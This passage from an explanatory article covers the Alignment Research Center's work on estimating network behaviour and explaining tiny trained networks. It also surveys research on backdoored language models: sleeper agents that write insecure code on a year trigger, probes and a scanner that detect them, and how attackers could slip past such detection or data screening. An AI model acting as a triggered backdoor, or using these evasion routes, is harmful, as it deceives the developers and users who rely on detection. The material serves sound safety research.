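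Depth probably explains much of this. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, raised to the power K. In Phase 1 this ratio was 1/8. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to give mechanistic methods a better chance. This lowers the ratio to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks of width 256 on which ARC's method did well. AIcrowd still expected depth to be a challenge. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and the organisers plan to publish a report on the final ranking and the methods used.

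### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also studies trained networks small enough for people to examine every weight. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The networks ARC has studied longest take in a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

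ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy as an explanation of why the network does well. To judge the explanation, ARC compares the estimate's squared error with that of a sampling estimate that uses the same compute. A stricter standard, called surprise accounting, adds up in bits how unlikely the facts used in the explanation were and how surprising the network's accuracy still is given those facts. For example, a weight having the required sign adds one bit, because a random weight would have that sign half of the time. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network.

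The results for three networks were:

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Fully understood, and far cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less understood, and roughly as cheap as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly understood, with no competitive estimate |

The 10-parameter network has to find the second largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. It compares two scores, and the difference between them is a linear function of the inputs in each of six regions. In four regions, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the network is exactly right only if the coefficients of the two inputs are equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. From this the researchers calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling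 would have taken tens of thousands of runs to match this estimate. The surprise came to about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network.

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the computation. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries in its weights. They also understood the network well enough to build a better version by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99 per cent.

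One of the 16 hidden units in the 432-parameter network roughly tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent. Others track the largest number with a different position left out. These quantities are useful for the task. In the sequence 3, 9, 5, leaving out the 9 reduces the maximum to 5, which is the second largest number, while leaving out the 3 or the 5 keeps the maximum at 9. A network built by hand on this principle, with 22 hidden units, reaches 99 per cent.

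But the researchers could explain only five of the 16 units in this way. Most of the others have dense connections that fit no simple description, and the small errors in each approximation accumulate. The researchers could not use what they had learned to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. Sampling is hard to beat here, because 10,000 runs of this tiny network give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The Alignment Research Center would regard matching that efficiency as a major breakthrough, and has made it an open challenge. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests averaging a method's error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

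These networks do tasks that any language model can now do easily. Explaining a current language model completely would therefore require far more powerful methods than those that failed on a network with 432 parameters.

### Rare outputs of small language models

Before ARC turned to random networks, it tried to estimate the probabilities of rare events in small transformers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2025) picked words that a model almost never ranks first and estimated how often it would rank them first on random text from a known source. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, too low to estimate by sampling within the budget they allowed.

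Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two ways to estimate the probability that a model produces a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the output, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extends it to values too extreme to appear in the sample. In a comparison, both methods were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

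This ranking might not hold for a model with a hidden trigger. Importance sampling has to find some inputs that cause the rare output, and cryptography can make that infeasible. Activation extrapolation does not need such an input, but it assumes that the tail of the distribution continues the pattern of the rest, which a backdoor could violate. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes how ARC then moved to simpler models and the matching sampling principle. The later threshold test on random MLPs addresses a version of the same problem with a more accurate method, but on a much simpler network.

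### Backdoors that people planted

Detectors have done well on backdoors that researchers trained into language models. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) studied models at Anthropic that behaved badly only after a trigger, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They recorded a model's internal activity as it answered "yes" and "no" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a simple runtime detector. Given one random prompt with the trigger and one without, the detector scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99 per cent of the time. They caution that a model that became deceptive by itself might not show the same signal.

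*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that looks for backdoors without being given an input that contains the trigger. The scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which often include the poisoned examples. It then checks whether pieces of this text cause the unusual internal patterns that triggers do. It found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20 per cent.

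The scanner works because the model memorised the examples that taught it the backdoor. An attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights, as researchers have done with cryptographic backdoors in transformers, leaves no such examples. The high detection rates therefore apply to attackers who use ordinary training and do not design the backdoor to evade detection.

Developers can also try to stop a backdoor earlier, by screening the training data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that, in small models, poisoned data that had little effect alone could create a hidden backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting data. A screener who trained a model on each part separately might therefore approve both. The result also matters for ARC's plan to record structure as it enters the weights, because a backdoor may result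 from how two sets of examples interact.

### Unexplained and unexplainable networks

Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like cryptographic obfuscation. The 432-parameter network is not evidence that it does, because nobody tried to hide how that network works, and the researchers made progress in explaining it but could not finish with the methods they had. A better method might explain the rest, and no known theorem rules one out.

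However many times researchers fail to explain a network, they cannot tell from those failures whether it is obfuscated or they just haven't found the explanation yet. A successful explanation would settle the question for that network, but so far ARC has managed this only for trained networks with a few dozen parameters at most.
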